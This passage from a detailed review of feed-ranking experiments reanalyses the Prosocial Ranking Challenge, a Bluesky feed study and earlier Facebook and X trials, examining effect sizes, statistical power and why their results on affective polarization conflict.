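Although the experiment ran for six months, no participant had used an altered feed for more than about four and a half months by the final survey. At the second survey, the three later rankings had been running on Facebook for only one to two weeks. Software faults also interrupted some of the rankings. The program that collected news posts from Facebook stopped working around the week of October 29, and Challenging Stereotypes was showing old posts for much of the final survey.

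### The fall in polarization

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization by asking participants to rate each party's voters on the feeling thermometer and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The researchers compared how the answers changed in the treatment and control groups. For example, if the gap in warmth grew by 1 degree in the control group and shrank by half a degree in the treatment group, the effect would be a reduction of 1.5 degrees.

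The researchers preregistered an analysis that combined all five rankings. The table shows the combined result and a separate estimate for each ranking in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean less polarization in one column and worse experiences in the other.

| Ranking | People | Affective polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
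| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
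| All five | 6,980 | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

The control group had 2,729 people. These counts include about 300 people who kept the extension but did not complete the first survey.

Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization when analyzed individually, and the data can't show that these two worked better than the others. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw rankings, Uprank Bridging and a version that also demoted hostile posts. The interval for Uprank Bridging includes a reduction of 0.042 SD, which is the estimate for the other version. The results therefore don't establish that promoting constructive posts works only if hostile posts are also demoted. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough by itself, but stresses that the evidence is a single null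 result.

All five estimates point toward less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of ranking might work. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, suggests that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarize people, so most alternatives would be an improvement. But all five rankings share one control group, as several of the 2020 experiments did, so the estimates are not fully independent.

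Stafford also counts the result as another success for the method behind Community Notes. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to that method, had the smallest estimated effect of the five.

### What moved on the thermometer

The 1.5-degree reduction in the thermometer gap is less certain than the change in the full index. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1, so it is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of the national rise in polarization, but at that rate the interval ranges from about five years of the rise to none.

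About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Compared with the control group, the treatment group's answers became 0.025 SD more favorable toward the other party and 0.028 SD less favorable toward their own. Neither change is significant by itself. If thermometer ratings changed in the same proportions, people warmed to the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found.

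Feeling less warmly toward one's own party may still be worthwhile, since people often rally behind their party during a campaign and the new feeds may have weakened this effect. But lower trust in both parties is not what most people mean when they hope for less polarization.

The index figure of 0.027 SD may also make the effect look smaller than it was. The thermometer gap had an SD of 35 degrees in this sample, so a 1.5-degree change is 0.042 SD, and the change in the question about friends is 0.034 SD. An index built from both should show a change of roughly that size. The published figures suggest that the researchers averaged the standardized answers but did not rescale the average, which varies less from person to person than the individual answers do.

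### Time on the platforms

*Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, by Stray and colleagues, supports its claim about engagement mainly with data on how long people actively used each site on their computers. The table shows the changes in minutes a day. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
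| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Published overall result | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |

The last column is not an exact sum of the others, and the paper does not explain why.

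The overall changes were less than half a minute a day, but people used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit, but rose by about 11% on X. Total time fell by about 2%, which is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a fall of almost 5%.

The published overall result seems to describe only the two Jigsaw rankings, since a separate analysis of just those two gives nearly the same figure as the published one on each of the three platforms. A simple average of all five rankings gives smaller changes: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The statistical method probably explains the difference, because it compares people on the same date and the same number of days into treatment. The control group's nominal start date matched that of the Jigsaw rankings,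 so there were almost no control participants to compare with the three later rankings. The polarization estimates use a different method and do not have this problem.

Nobody knows why people spent more time on X. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the alternative rankings a relief. That explanation fits four of the rankings but not Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with milder ones and cut time on X by about a sixth.

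Stafford also points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. A gain on X doesn't help Facebook's owner, and the extension changed all three sites at once, so some people may have moved from one to another. The results show that a company could use some of these rankings without losing a large share of its users' time, but not that it could do so without any loss.

### User experience, trust and news knowledge

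The surveys asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 SD. This is stronger evidence of a change than the polarization result, and most of it comes from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

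Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that posts contradicting people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that people missed the political posts that the software had replaced with posts from accounts they did not follow. The last explanation is doubtful because Add News replaced nothing, and Diverse Approval replaced political posts in the same way without a detectable loss. The organizers add in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they never had a chance to test the rankings on users and improve them.

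Of the two rankings with the clearest effect on polarization, Add News made people's experiences worse, while Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on those experiences. On this evidence, the second would be the safer choice for a platform choosing between them.

Trust in people in general, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which was also statistically significant. Well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other side's support for violence did not detectably change.

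Knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, even with Add News, whose designers had hoped to increase it. Participants judged whether five headlines were true or false. Those with Add News scored 0.089 standard deviations lower than the control group, but the interval runs from 0.22 lower to 0.04 higher. A five-question test is too crude to rule out a modest benefit.

### How secure the result is

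The preregistration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) lists ten primary outcomes, with affective polarization fourth. If a treatment has no effect, testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Stray and colleagues describe no correction for this. The simplest correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The polarization result, with a p-value of about 0.02, does not meet that threshold, although the finding that user experience worsened does.

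That correction may be too strict here. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers are unlikely to have picked that outcome from the list after seeing the results. They had also committed in advance to combining the rankings. Still, they report a significant effect on time spent, even though their registered primary outcome, total time across the three platforms, did not change significantly.

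The polarization result is based on about 5,000 of the 9,386 participants (53%). The analysis compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones, so it needs people who answered at least one survey after the first. The treatment and control groups answered later surveys at almost the same rate, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group.

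The organizers had planned for 1,500 people per ranking to detect effects of 0.1 SD. Surveying the same people repeatedly made the experiment more precise than planned, but the effects were also much smaller than 0.1 SD. By the usual rule of thumb, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.034 SD in the combined analysis and about 0.05 SD for a single ranking. All the statistically significant polarization estimates are below these thresholds, so chance has probably inflated them somewhat.

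Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their treatment, the reduction was only 0.015 SD and not significant. The result may therefore also depend on X, with changes to Facebook and Reddit doing little, but the smaller estimate could easily be due to chance. Adding people who used X for no more than five minutes a week brought the estimate back to 0.027 SD, and such light users can't have been much affected by what they saw there.

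### Would the effect grow on a real platform?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of these rankings, for three reasons. They could not change feeds on phones, but a platform could. People who become less polarized may also share posts that are less polarizing, which would affect their friends. And if constructive posts reached more people, politicians, journalists and other prominent users might write more of them.

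The first reason is plausible. Participants used the three sites on their computers for roughly ten minutes a day, while half reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The extension therefore affected only a small part of what they saw there. But the effect might not grow in proportion to exposure. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, five extra weeks away, on phones as well as computers, reduced affective polarization by only about 0.03 SD.

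The experiment in which hiding toxic posts led people to write less toxic ones gives some support to the second reason. Stray and colleagues could look for a similar effect in the 1.2 million posts and comments they collected from participants, but they had not yet analyzed the text when they announced their results. Even if participants wrote differently, the experiment would not show how their friends responded.

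The third reason is the most important and the least tested. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that, in general, ranking rewards some messages, teaches people what spreads, and gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. The six-month experiment, like those in 2020, changed too few feeds to test this.

Those incentives could also backfire if people learn to write whatever scores well, for example by adding a personal story and some polite phrases to a partisan attack. This could easily happen, since a platform that used the discarded nuance score would have rewarded people for writing longer comments.

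The organizers also describe the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and potentially compounding, unlike those of a single conversation or quiz, which wear off. A platform can leave a ranking in place, but the published estimate can't show whether the effect was growing, steady or fading. It averages the two later surveys, and about 60% of their responses came from the week before the election, when three of the rankings had been running for a month or less.

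Members of the team have since built MySky, a feed that anyone can use on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outside developers offer their own feeds. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). It scores each post for predicted engagement and for constructiveness, and users set the weight of each with a slider. Because people choose the feed and its settings, comparing them with other Bluesky users would not show how MySky affects their attitudes.

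The constructiveness score builds on the Jigsaw software used in the experiment (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, 2026). Jigsaw offered that software through its *Perspective API*, which it will shut down on December 31, 2026. After that, other researchers will need a substitute to repeat the test of either Jigsaw ranking.

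## 2024–2026: Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Stray and colleagues could only rearrange, replace or add to the posts that Facebook, X and Reddit had already selected. Around the same election, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built entire feeds and ran them on Bluesky for eight weeks. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that a feed ranked by engagement showed people more toxic and political posts than a chronological one. A redesigned version reduced this exposure without making the feed less enjoyable. People with the chronological feed saw less hostility between the parties and reported feeling less of it themselves, but the experiment was too small to measure the change in their own feelings well.

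### How the feeds worked

Anyone who builds a feed for Bluesky can draw on a live stream of every public post, so researchers can control what a participant sees without a partnership like the one with Meta. Brady and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three feeds.

The chronological feed put the newest posts first. It used posts sampled from all of Bluesky, while the chronological feeds in earlier experiments used posts from the accounts people followed.

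The engagement feed started with the most popular posts of the past day and week. Software turned the text of each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content got similar lists. It then picked the posts closest to those the user had liked.

The third feed, called "diversified extremity", began with the same selection but rescored the political posts. It lowered posts that software classified as toxic and posts by "superposters", accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours. It raised posts that made specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. Other posts kept their engagement ranking.

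The adjustment was mild in a pilot version, which did not yet penalize superposters:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × toxicity + 1.02 × constructiveness) ÷ (toxicity + constructiveness)

With 1,000 likes each, an entirely toxic post would score 6.67 and an entirely constructive one 7.05. The toxic post would need only about 1,480 likes to match the constructive one's score. In the pilot's simulated feeds, 4.3% of posts were toxic when ranked by engagement, compared with 2.8% after rescoring. Each feed had at most 250 posts, so the difference was fewer than four posts per feed.

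### How a feed could mislead people about what is normal

The experiment tested an explanation of polarization that earlier experiments had not. A small minority of users, mostly strong partisans, writes most of the toxic political posts. If engagement ranking spreads those posts, readers may conclude that hostility is common and socially acceptable. They might then write more hostile posts themselves, or dislike the other party more because they believe its members hate them.

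People can also misjudge their own side this way. Brady and colleagues describe Bluesky as very left-leaning, so a feed that relied on posts from the opposing party might run short of them. A feed that shows fewer extreme posts can still give users a more accurate picture of their own party.

### What the referees changed

*Nature* reviewed the plan before the experiment and the results afterward, and published both rounds of review in a *Peer Review File*. Two referees doubted that the experiment could detect a change in hostility. The first plan had 1,600 participants, or about 530 per feed, and one referee noted that Levy had found only small effects with about eleven times as many people. The team raised the target to 2,000, made participants' own hostility an exploratory outcome, and made beliefs about other people the main survey outcomes.

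Another referee was not fully persuaded by this change and called such beliefs "lower hanging fruit", easier to shift than votes or attitudes. Because participants might also guess which answers the researchers hoped for, the team told them only that they might or might not notice a difference in their feeds.

The referees also objected to recruiting people who had never used Bluesky. These participants would have had anonymous accounts, no friends on the platform and no reputation to protect, and could have logged in, liked one post and left. The team switched to active Bluesky users.

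| | Early plan | Experiment as run |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,600 people new to Bluesky | 2,000 existing users |
| Own hostility toward the other party | Main outcome | Exploratory outcome |
| Redesigned feed | At most 75% of partisan posts from the user's own side | No quota by party |
| Timing | Ended the day before the election | Five to six weeks before the election, two to three after |

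All of these changes came before *Nature* approved the plan. Afterward, with the editor's permission, the team lowered the participation required for inclusion from 75% of the study to five of the eight weeks.

One referee asked whether the engagement feed was meant to imitate a commercial one or simply maximize engagement. The researchers replied that it was mainly meant to maximize engagement, although they had used Twitter's published code as a guide. The feed was still much simpler than X's current system. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) nevertheless presents the results as evidence about the algorithms of major platforms, none of which the experiment tested.

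The same referee suggested adding a group that kept Bluesky's ordinary feeds. The team declined because it wasn't sure it could find enough participants. The results therefore compare the three feeds with one another but don't show whether any of them improves on the ordinary ones.

### Who took part

Participants were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Bluesky at least once a week. They agreed to log in twice a day and received a survey every Sunday. Of the 2,000 who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 stayed long enough to be counted.

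Dropout ranged from 17.2% with the diversified extremity feed to 21.8% with the chronological one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results also held when the researchers included people who had taken part less. A bigger concern is that they filled in each missing answer with the average for that person's group. They had planned this in advance, but it tends to make results look more precise than they are.

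### What each feed showed

Brady and colleagues compared each feed with about 100,000 posts a day from across Bluesky to see how typical it was. The chronological feed was close to the platform's average. The engagement feed contained more toxic and political posts than average, and more posts about social groups, moral judgments or emotions. The diversified extremity feed also overrepresented this material, but by less. Most of its advantage over the engagement feed shrank after the election.

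Much of the toxic material came from accounts the user did not follow. Toxicity peaked at 15.8% of posts from those accounts, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. The difference appeared in all three feeds, so it doesn't depend on ranking by engagement.

The redesigned feed was meant to show more constructive posts, but it contained slightly fewer than the engagement feed. The researchers found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that the software classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. In both engagement-based feeds, superposters wrote more constructively on average than other users, so penalizing them removed some posts the team wanted to promote.

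The software that detected posts about social groups also performed poorly, agreeing with human coders only 62% of the time. After the experiment, the team relabeled the posts using a language model that agreed 80% of the time. The results for these posts then looked more like those for moral and emotional content.

### What people thought was normal

The surveys asked what percentage of posts on Bluesky were political, emotional or toxic. An early draft asked about "your Bluesky social network", but a referee warned that people might describe their own feeds. The surveys also asked participants how acceptable they found it for others to post toxic political content, and how acceptable they thought other users would find it if the participants posted such content themselves.

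The table shows differences between the groups before the election. Guesses are in percentage points, and acceptability is on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological | Diversified extremity compared with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed share of political posts | −3.2* | −0.1 |
| Guessed share of toxic political posts | −3.8* | +1.5 |
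| Guessed share of emotional posts | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Acceptability of toxic posts, two questions | −5.2* and −4.2* | +3.4* and +3.9* |

These results contradict the proposed explanation. People with the engagement feed saw more toxic and political posts than people with the chronological feed, yet guessed that such posts were less common on Bluesky. The difference in guesses was no longer significant after the election. The redesigned feed did not detectably change the guesses.

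The lower guesses were also more accurate. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 points and of political posts by about 37. Brady and colleagues describe the engagement feed as lowering accuracy, but a positive score on their scale is an overestimate, so the lower scores here mean smaller errors. The size of the errors depends partly on how rude a post must be for the software to classify it as toxic, but that threshold affects all three groups equally, so it can't explain the differences between them.

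The guesses may have been lower because the engagement feed made Bluesky look like a place for hobbies. Even among its political and social posts, the most common hashtags were about art and books, whereas those in the chronological feed were more often about politics and the news. Nobody tested this explanation, and the diversified extremity feed had similar hashtags.

People with the engagement feed found toxic posts less acceptable both before and after the election, which also went against the prediction. Perhaps seeing more of these posts made people disapprove of them. If so, a feed that hides toxic posts could make people slightly more tolerant of them, and the redesigned feed did move its users in that direction.

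That last result is less secure, because the team did not correct its main results for the number of tests. A referee objected that predicting the direction of an effect doesn't remove the need for a correction. The team conceded the point but kept the planned analysis and corrected only the exploratory results. The engagement feed's effect on acceptability before the election would remain statistically significant under most corrections, on at least one of the two questions, but the redesigned feed's effects might not.

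### Other people's hostility and one's own

The surveys also asked participants how warmly they thought each party felt toward the other, and how warmly they felt toward the opposing party. The two answers can change separately. Suppose a Democrat rates Republicans at 25 degrees and guesses that Republicans rate Democrats at 10. If a calmer feed raises the guess to 15, the Democrat believes Republicans feel warmer toward Democrats than before, but may still rate Republicans at 25.

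According to one referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*, people with the chronological feed perceived less animosity between the parties than people with the engagement feed, and felt less of it themselves. The referee did not report such a benefit for the diversified extremity feed, even though that feed was meant to reduce misperceptions.

The finding about perceived animosity fits the idea that feeds affect what people believe about others. But the same people did not think toxic posts were rarer or less acceptable, so it is unclear how feeds affect those beliefs. The experiment also can't show that the change in beliefs caused the change in feelings, since the researchers randomized only the feeds.

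The finding about people's own feelings needs more caution. With about 490 people per feed, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 0.18 SD by the usual approximation. Weekly surveys lower that somewhat, but it remains about twice the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. If the true effect on Bluesky was about as small, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any statistically significant estimate would probably be too large.

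The finding also differs from the null result for chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. However, the chronological feed increased the share of political posts on those platforms, while on Bluesky it contained fewer political posts than the engagement feed.

Brady and colleagues found no effect on opinions about abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes or health care. Before the election, people with the engagement feed were 0.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than people with the chronological feed (95% interval −0.8 to 1.8).

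### Enjoyment and use

Participants rated statements such as "I enjoy using BlueSky for my daily social media activities" from 1 to 7. Northwestern University reports that the redesigned feed did not hurt their overall experience, but the experiment could not have detected a loss as small as the one Stray and colleagues found with their five rankings.

The feeds also had no detectable effect on how often people liked, shared or wrote hostile or political posts. But these actions were so rare that the estimates are very imprecise. For most kinds of content, Brady and colleagues could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people imitate the hostility they see.

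Weekly logins hardly differed between the feeds either. The researchers take this as a sign that a platform can reduce toxic content without losing activity. But the study required participants to log in twice a day, so logins are a poor guide to how much they would have chosen to use each feed.

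## Which differences in design explain the conflicting results

The main experiments differ in what the researchers changed, whose feeds they changed and what they measured. In the table, a plus sign means more conservative, more extreme or more polarized answers, except in the rows on warmth, where it means warmer feelings toward the other party.

| Experiment | Change, and what it was compared with | Platform and year | People | Length | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) |
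|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Posts from opposing politicians; no invitation | Twitter, 2017 | 1,239 | 1 month | Policy opinions, 7-point scale | Republicans +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21); Democrats −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Levy | Offer of opposing news; offer of like-minded news | Facebook, 2018 | 17,635 | 2 months | Affective polarization index | −0.033 SD (about −0.06 to −0.01) |
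| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed; ranked feed | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | Affective polarization | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | No reshares; normal feed | Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | Affective polarization | About +0.012 SD (−0.005 to 0.030) |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources; normal feed | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | Affective polarization | About −0.009 SD (−0.031 to 0.013) |
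| Allcott and colleagues | No political ads; normal feed | Facebook, 2020 | 36,906 | 6 weeks | Affective polarization | −0.002 SD (−0.037 to 0.032) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on; left off | X, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions; partisanship and affective polarization | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21); −0.004 SD (about −0.04 to 0.03) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off; left on | X, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Opinions; partisanship and affective polarization | +0.02 SD (about −0.03 to 0.06); +0.002 SD (about −0.02 to 0.03) |
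| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts demoted; normal feed | X, 2024 | 727 | 1 week | Warmth toward the other party | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added; normal feed | X, 2024 | 529 | 1 week | Warmth toward the other party | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings; normal feeds | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Up to 4½ months by the last survey | Affective polarization index | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |
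| Brady and colleagues | Engagement feed; chronological feed | Bluesky, 2024 | 1,475 | 8 weeks | Extremity of opinions, 100-point scale | +0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) |

The intervals for reshares and like-minded sources are unweighted and were published by Dean Eckles. The one for like-minded sources is used here on the assumption that Eckles was describing affective polarization. The intervals for Gauthier and colleagues' results on affective polarization are derived from the published P-values.

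### How far apart the results are

The next table shows effects on affective polarization in degrees on the feeling thermometer, which makes them easier to compare. It converts effects reported in standard deviations by multiplying them by 26.7 degrees, the standard deviation of the party gap in 1978. Negative numbers always mean less polarization, so warmer feelings toward the other party have a minus sign.

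| Measure | What changed | Effect in degrees | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-party warmth | Hostile posts demoted, X | −2.1 | −4.1 to −0.2 |
| Out-party warmth | Hostile posts added, X | +2.5 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| Out-party warmth | Five new rankings | −0.7 | −1.6 to 0.2 |
| Party gap | Opposing news offered, Facebook | −0.6 | About −1.2 to 0.1 |
| Party gap | Five new rankings | −1.5 | −3.0 to 0.1 |
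| Index | Opposing news offered, Facebook | −0.9 | −1.6 to −0.3 |
| Index | Five new rankings | −0.7 | −1.4 to −0.1 |
| Index | Like-minded sources demoted, Facebook | −0.2 | −0.8 to 0.3 |
| Index | Reshares removed, Facebook | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Index | Political ads removed, Facebook | −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.9 |
| Index | Political ads removed, Instagram | +0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Index | Algorithm switched on, X | −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.8 |
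| Index | Algorithm switched off, X | +0.1 | −0.7 to 0.8 |

The conversion is rough. The party gap had a spread of 35 degrees in Stray and colleagues' sample, and using that spread would make the figure in every index row about a third larger. The warmth figure for the five rankings also depends on the assumption that thermometer ratings moved in proportion to the broader index. The interval for the 2020 chronological feeds was probably about as wide as the one for political ads, roughly a degree either way.

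Even so, calling some results reductions and others null makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Every row except the one on reshares is consistent with a half-degree effect, in which changes meant to calm a feed lower polarization and adding hostile posts or switching the algorithm on raises it. For reshares, the interval allows a reduction of no more than 0.1 degrees.

The difference between two estimates is a better test of whether they agree than whether their intervals overlap. If the experiments are independent and the estimates have standard errors a and b, the standard error of the difference is √(a² + b²). The standard error is about 1.0 degree for the effect of demoting hostile posts on X and about 0.3 for the effect of demoting like-minded sources on Facebook, which gives about 1.04 for the difference. The two estimates differ by 1.9 degrees, with an interval of −0.2 to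 3.9, so chance could explain the contrast. Averaging the X estimate with the one from the experiment that added hostile posts gives stronger evidence of a contrast, with a difference of 2.0 degrees and an interval of 0.4 to 3.6, but nobody preregistered that comparison.

The reshares result differs more clearly from the two reductions measured with an index, by 1.2 degrees from Levy's (0.4 to 2.0) and by 1.1 degrees from Stray and colleagues' (0.3 to 1.8). But there was little reason to expect removing reshares to have the same effect as adding opposing news, so these results can differ without contradicting each other.

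Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one is the only change that researchers have tested in nearly the same form on several large platforms. It had no detectable effect on affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X. On Bluesky, people with the chronological feed reported less hostility than people with the engagement feed, but both feeds drew on posts from across the platform.

The results on opinions are harder to reconcile. Republicans on Twitter moved 0.11 SD away from the views they were shown, while people who switched on X's algorithm moved 0.12 SD toward the content it added. Levy found almost no movement with a much larger sample.

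### How the same result can equal one year or two and a half

By their own yardstick, Stray and colleagues reversed two and a half years of rising polarization. By the one Cunningham uses, 1.1 SD over 40 years or 0.0275 SD a year, they reversed only one. Both figures come from the same people's answers, and three choices account for the difference:

| Calculation | Years of national change |
|---|---|
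| 1.48 degrees, at 0.6 degrees a year | 2.5 |
| 1.48 degrees, at 0.73 degrees a year | 2.0 |
| The same change as 0.042 SD of the 2024 sample, at 0.0275 SD a year | 1.5 |
| The whole index, 0.027 SD, at 0.0275 SD a year | 1.0 |

The first choice is which yearly rate to use. A line through all the national surveys gives 0.6 degrees a year, while the rounded figure of 1.1 SD over 40 years gives 0.73.

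Second, answers varied much more in the 2024 sample than in the 1978 national survey, so a standard deviation (SD) was larger in 2024. Dividing an effect measured in 2024 SDs by a trend measured in 1978 SDs therefore makes the effect look smaller.

The last step replaces the thermometer with the full index, which gives a smaller figure, mainly because of how the researchers seem to have averaged the answers.

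Two and a half years is therefore the better match for the thermometer result. But multiplying every index result by 2.5 would be a mistake, because the two measures nearly agree in Levy's experiment. There, 0.58 degrees is about one year of national change, and 0.033 SD is about 1.2 years.

Stray and colleagues also compare their estimate of 1.5 degrees with a reduction of 0.96 degrees in Levy's experiment. The 0.96 figure covers only people who subscribed to opposing outlets, while their own estimate covers everyone assigned to a new ranking. Levy's estimate for everyone offered the outlets, 0.58 degrees, is therefore a closer match.

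### Ranking the explanations

An explanation is more convincing when its evidence comes from within one experiment, where feeds were assigned at random, than from comparing two experiments, which usually differ in many ways at once. By that standard, the choice of outcome is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results, followed by statistical power and then the amount of hostile content. Whether an experiment switched an algorithm on or off explains some results on opinions but none on hostility. Dropout is a possible explanation that nobody has confirmed. The platform and the election season explain little on their own, and duration explains least.

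### Feelings and opinions respond differently

Levy measured both feelings and opinions in the same people, as did Gauthier and colleagues. Levy's participants felt slightly better about the other party without changing their opinions. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed participants' opinions but not their feelings. No experiment in the first table detected a change in both.

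Much of the apparent conflict disappears when these outcomes are considered separately. Bail and colleagues found that Republicans became more conservative, which does not contradict Piccardi and colleagues' finding that people felt warmer toward the other party. But separating the outcomes can't explain why Levy found no shift in opinions while the two experiments on Twitter and X did. It also can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues' result differs from the null results on Facebook, since both concern hostility.

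Even studies that all measure hostility can get different results if they ask about different groups. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that people who read such news became colder toward people who disagreed with them on several issues, including immigration, but not toward the opposing party or ideology.

### Small samples and inflated estimates

The largest effect on hostility comes from the experiments with the fewest people. In the experiment that demoted hostile posts on X, the standard error was about 1.0 degree, so only an estimate of about 2 degrees or more could reach significance. If the true effect were 1 degree, every significant result in the expected direction would be at least about double the true effect. An effect of 1 degree on X would be hard to distinguish from the null results on Facebook.

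However, chance is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. If hostile posts had no effect, both of Piccardi and colleagues' experiments would give significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 tries (0.025 × 0.025).

Stray and colleagues also tried to measure something similar to the immediate effects that Piccardi and colleagues found. Each week they placed a short survey in participants' feeds, which sometimes asked how warmly participants felt toward the other party and sometimes whether reading the platform made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The new rankings had no significant effect on either answer. The researchers suggest that too few people responded, so this is only weak evidence against immediate effects.

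Low power can also hide a real effect. Even the large 2020 experiments would usually have failed to detect a true reduction of half a degree. Low power therefore helps explain the conflicting results, because it inflates some estimates and leaves other small effects undetected.

### Hostile posts, and how many of them

Researchers often explain the conflict by saying that a post's tone matters more than its source. Consistent with this, demoting hostile posts on X made people warmer toward the other party, while demoting like-minded sources on Facebook did not. Piccardi and colleagues also found that three kinds of hostile post were associated with colder feelings at the end of their study: those expressing partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased views of politicized facts. This analysis was exploratory, and some of these attitudes often appear in the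 same posts, so it can't show which of them made feelings colder.

The chronological feed on Facebook is the main counterexample. It cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half and had no detectable effect on polarization. But half of a small number is still small. On X, the extension removed about 15 hostile posts a day and warmth rose by 2.11 degrees, or about 0.14 degrees per daily post. If each uncivil post on Facebook mattered as much, the two Facebook experiments should have had these effects:

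| Experiment | Fewer hostile or uncivil posts a day | Expected reduction | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts demoted, X | 15 | 2.1 degrees | 2.8 degrees |
| Chronological feed, Facebook | About 4 | 0.6 degrees | About 1.3 degrees |
| Like-minded sources demoted, Facebook | 1.2 | 0.2 degrees | About 0.8 degrees |

By this calculation, all three results are compatible. Even if a hostile post had the same effect everywhere, the Facebook experiments would still have shown no detectable effect because they removed so few hostile posts.

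The experiment that added hostile posts does not fit this explanation. About four extra posts a day made people 2.48 degrees colder, or about 0.6 degrees for each extra daily post. At that rate, the chronological feed should have reduced polarization by about 2.5 degrees, which the 2020 experiment would have detected easily. Two explanations for the discrepancy are reasonable but untested. The posts added on X were among the most hostile available, while Facebook's uncivil posts presumably included much rudeness unrelated to parties. The chronological feed also increased political and untrustworthy content, which may have offset part of the benefit.

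The number of altered posts is much less useful for explaining the results if we ignore what the posts contained. Nyhan and colleagues removed 51 like-minded posts a day and detected no effect. Levy's offer slightly reduced hostility, though it added only about two opposing news posts a day to the feeds he could observe.

Levy's result is also a problem for the idea that only tone matters, because he did not remove any hostile posts. Neither did Add News, one of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, and it had the largest estimated effect of the five (−0.044 SD). Perhaps news from a range of outlets reduces hostility by itself. The reshares experiment fits this idea loosely, since it removed a lot of political news and its estimate leans slightly toward more polarization. The 2023 X experiment doesn't fit, because switching the algorithm on cut the share of posts from news organizations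 by more than half and affective polarization stayed the same.

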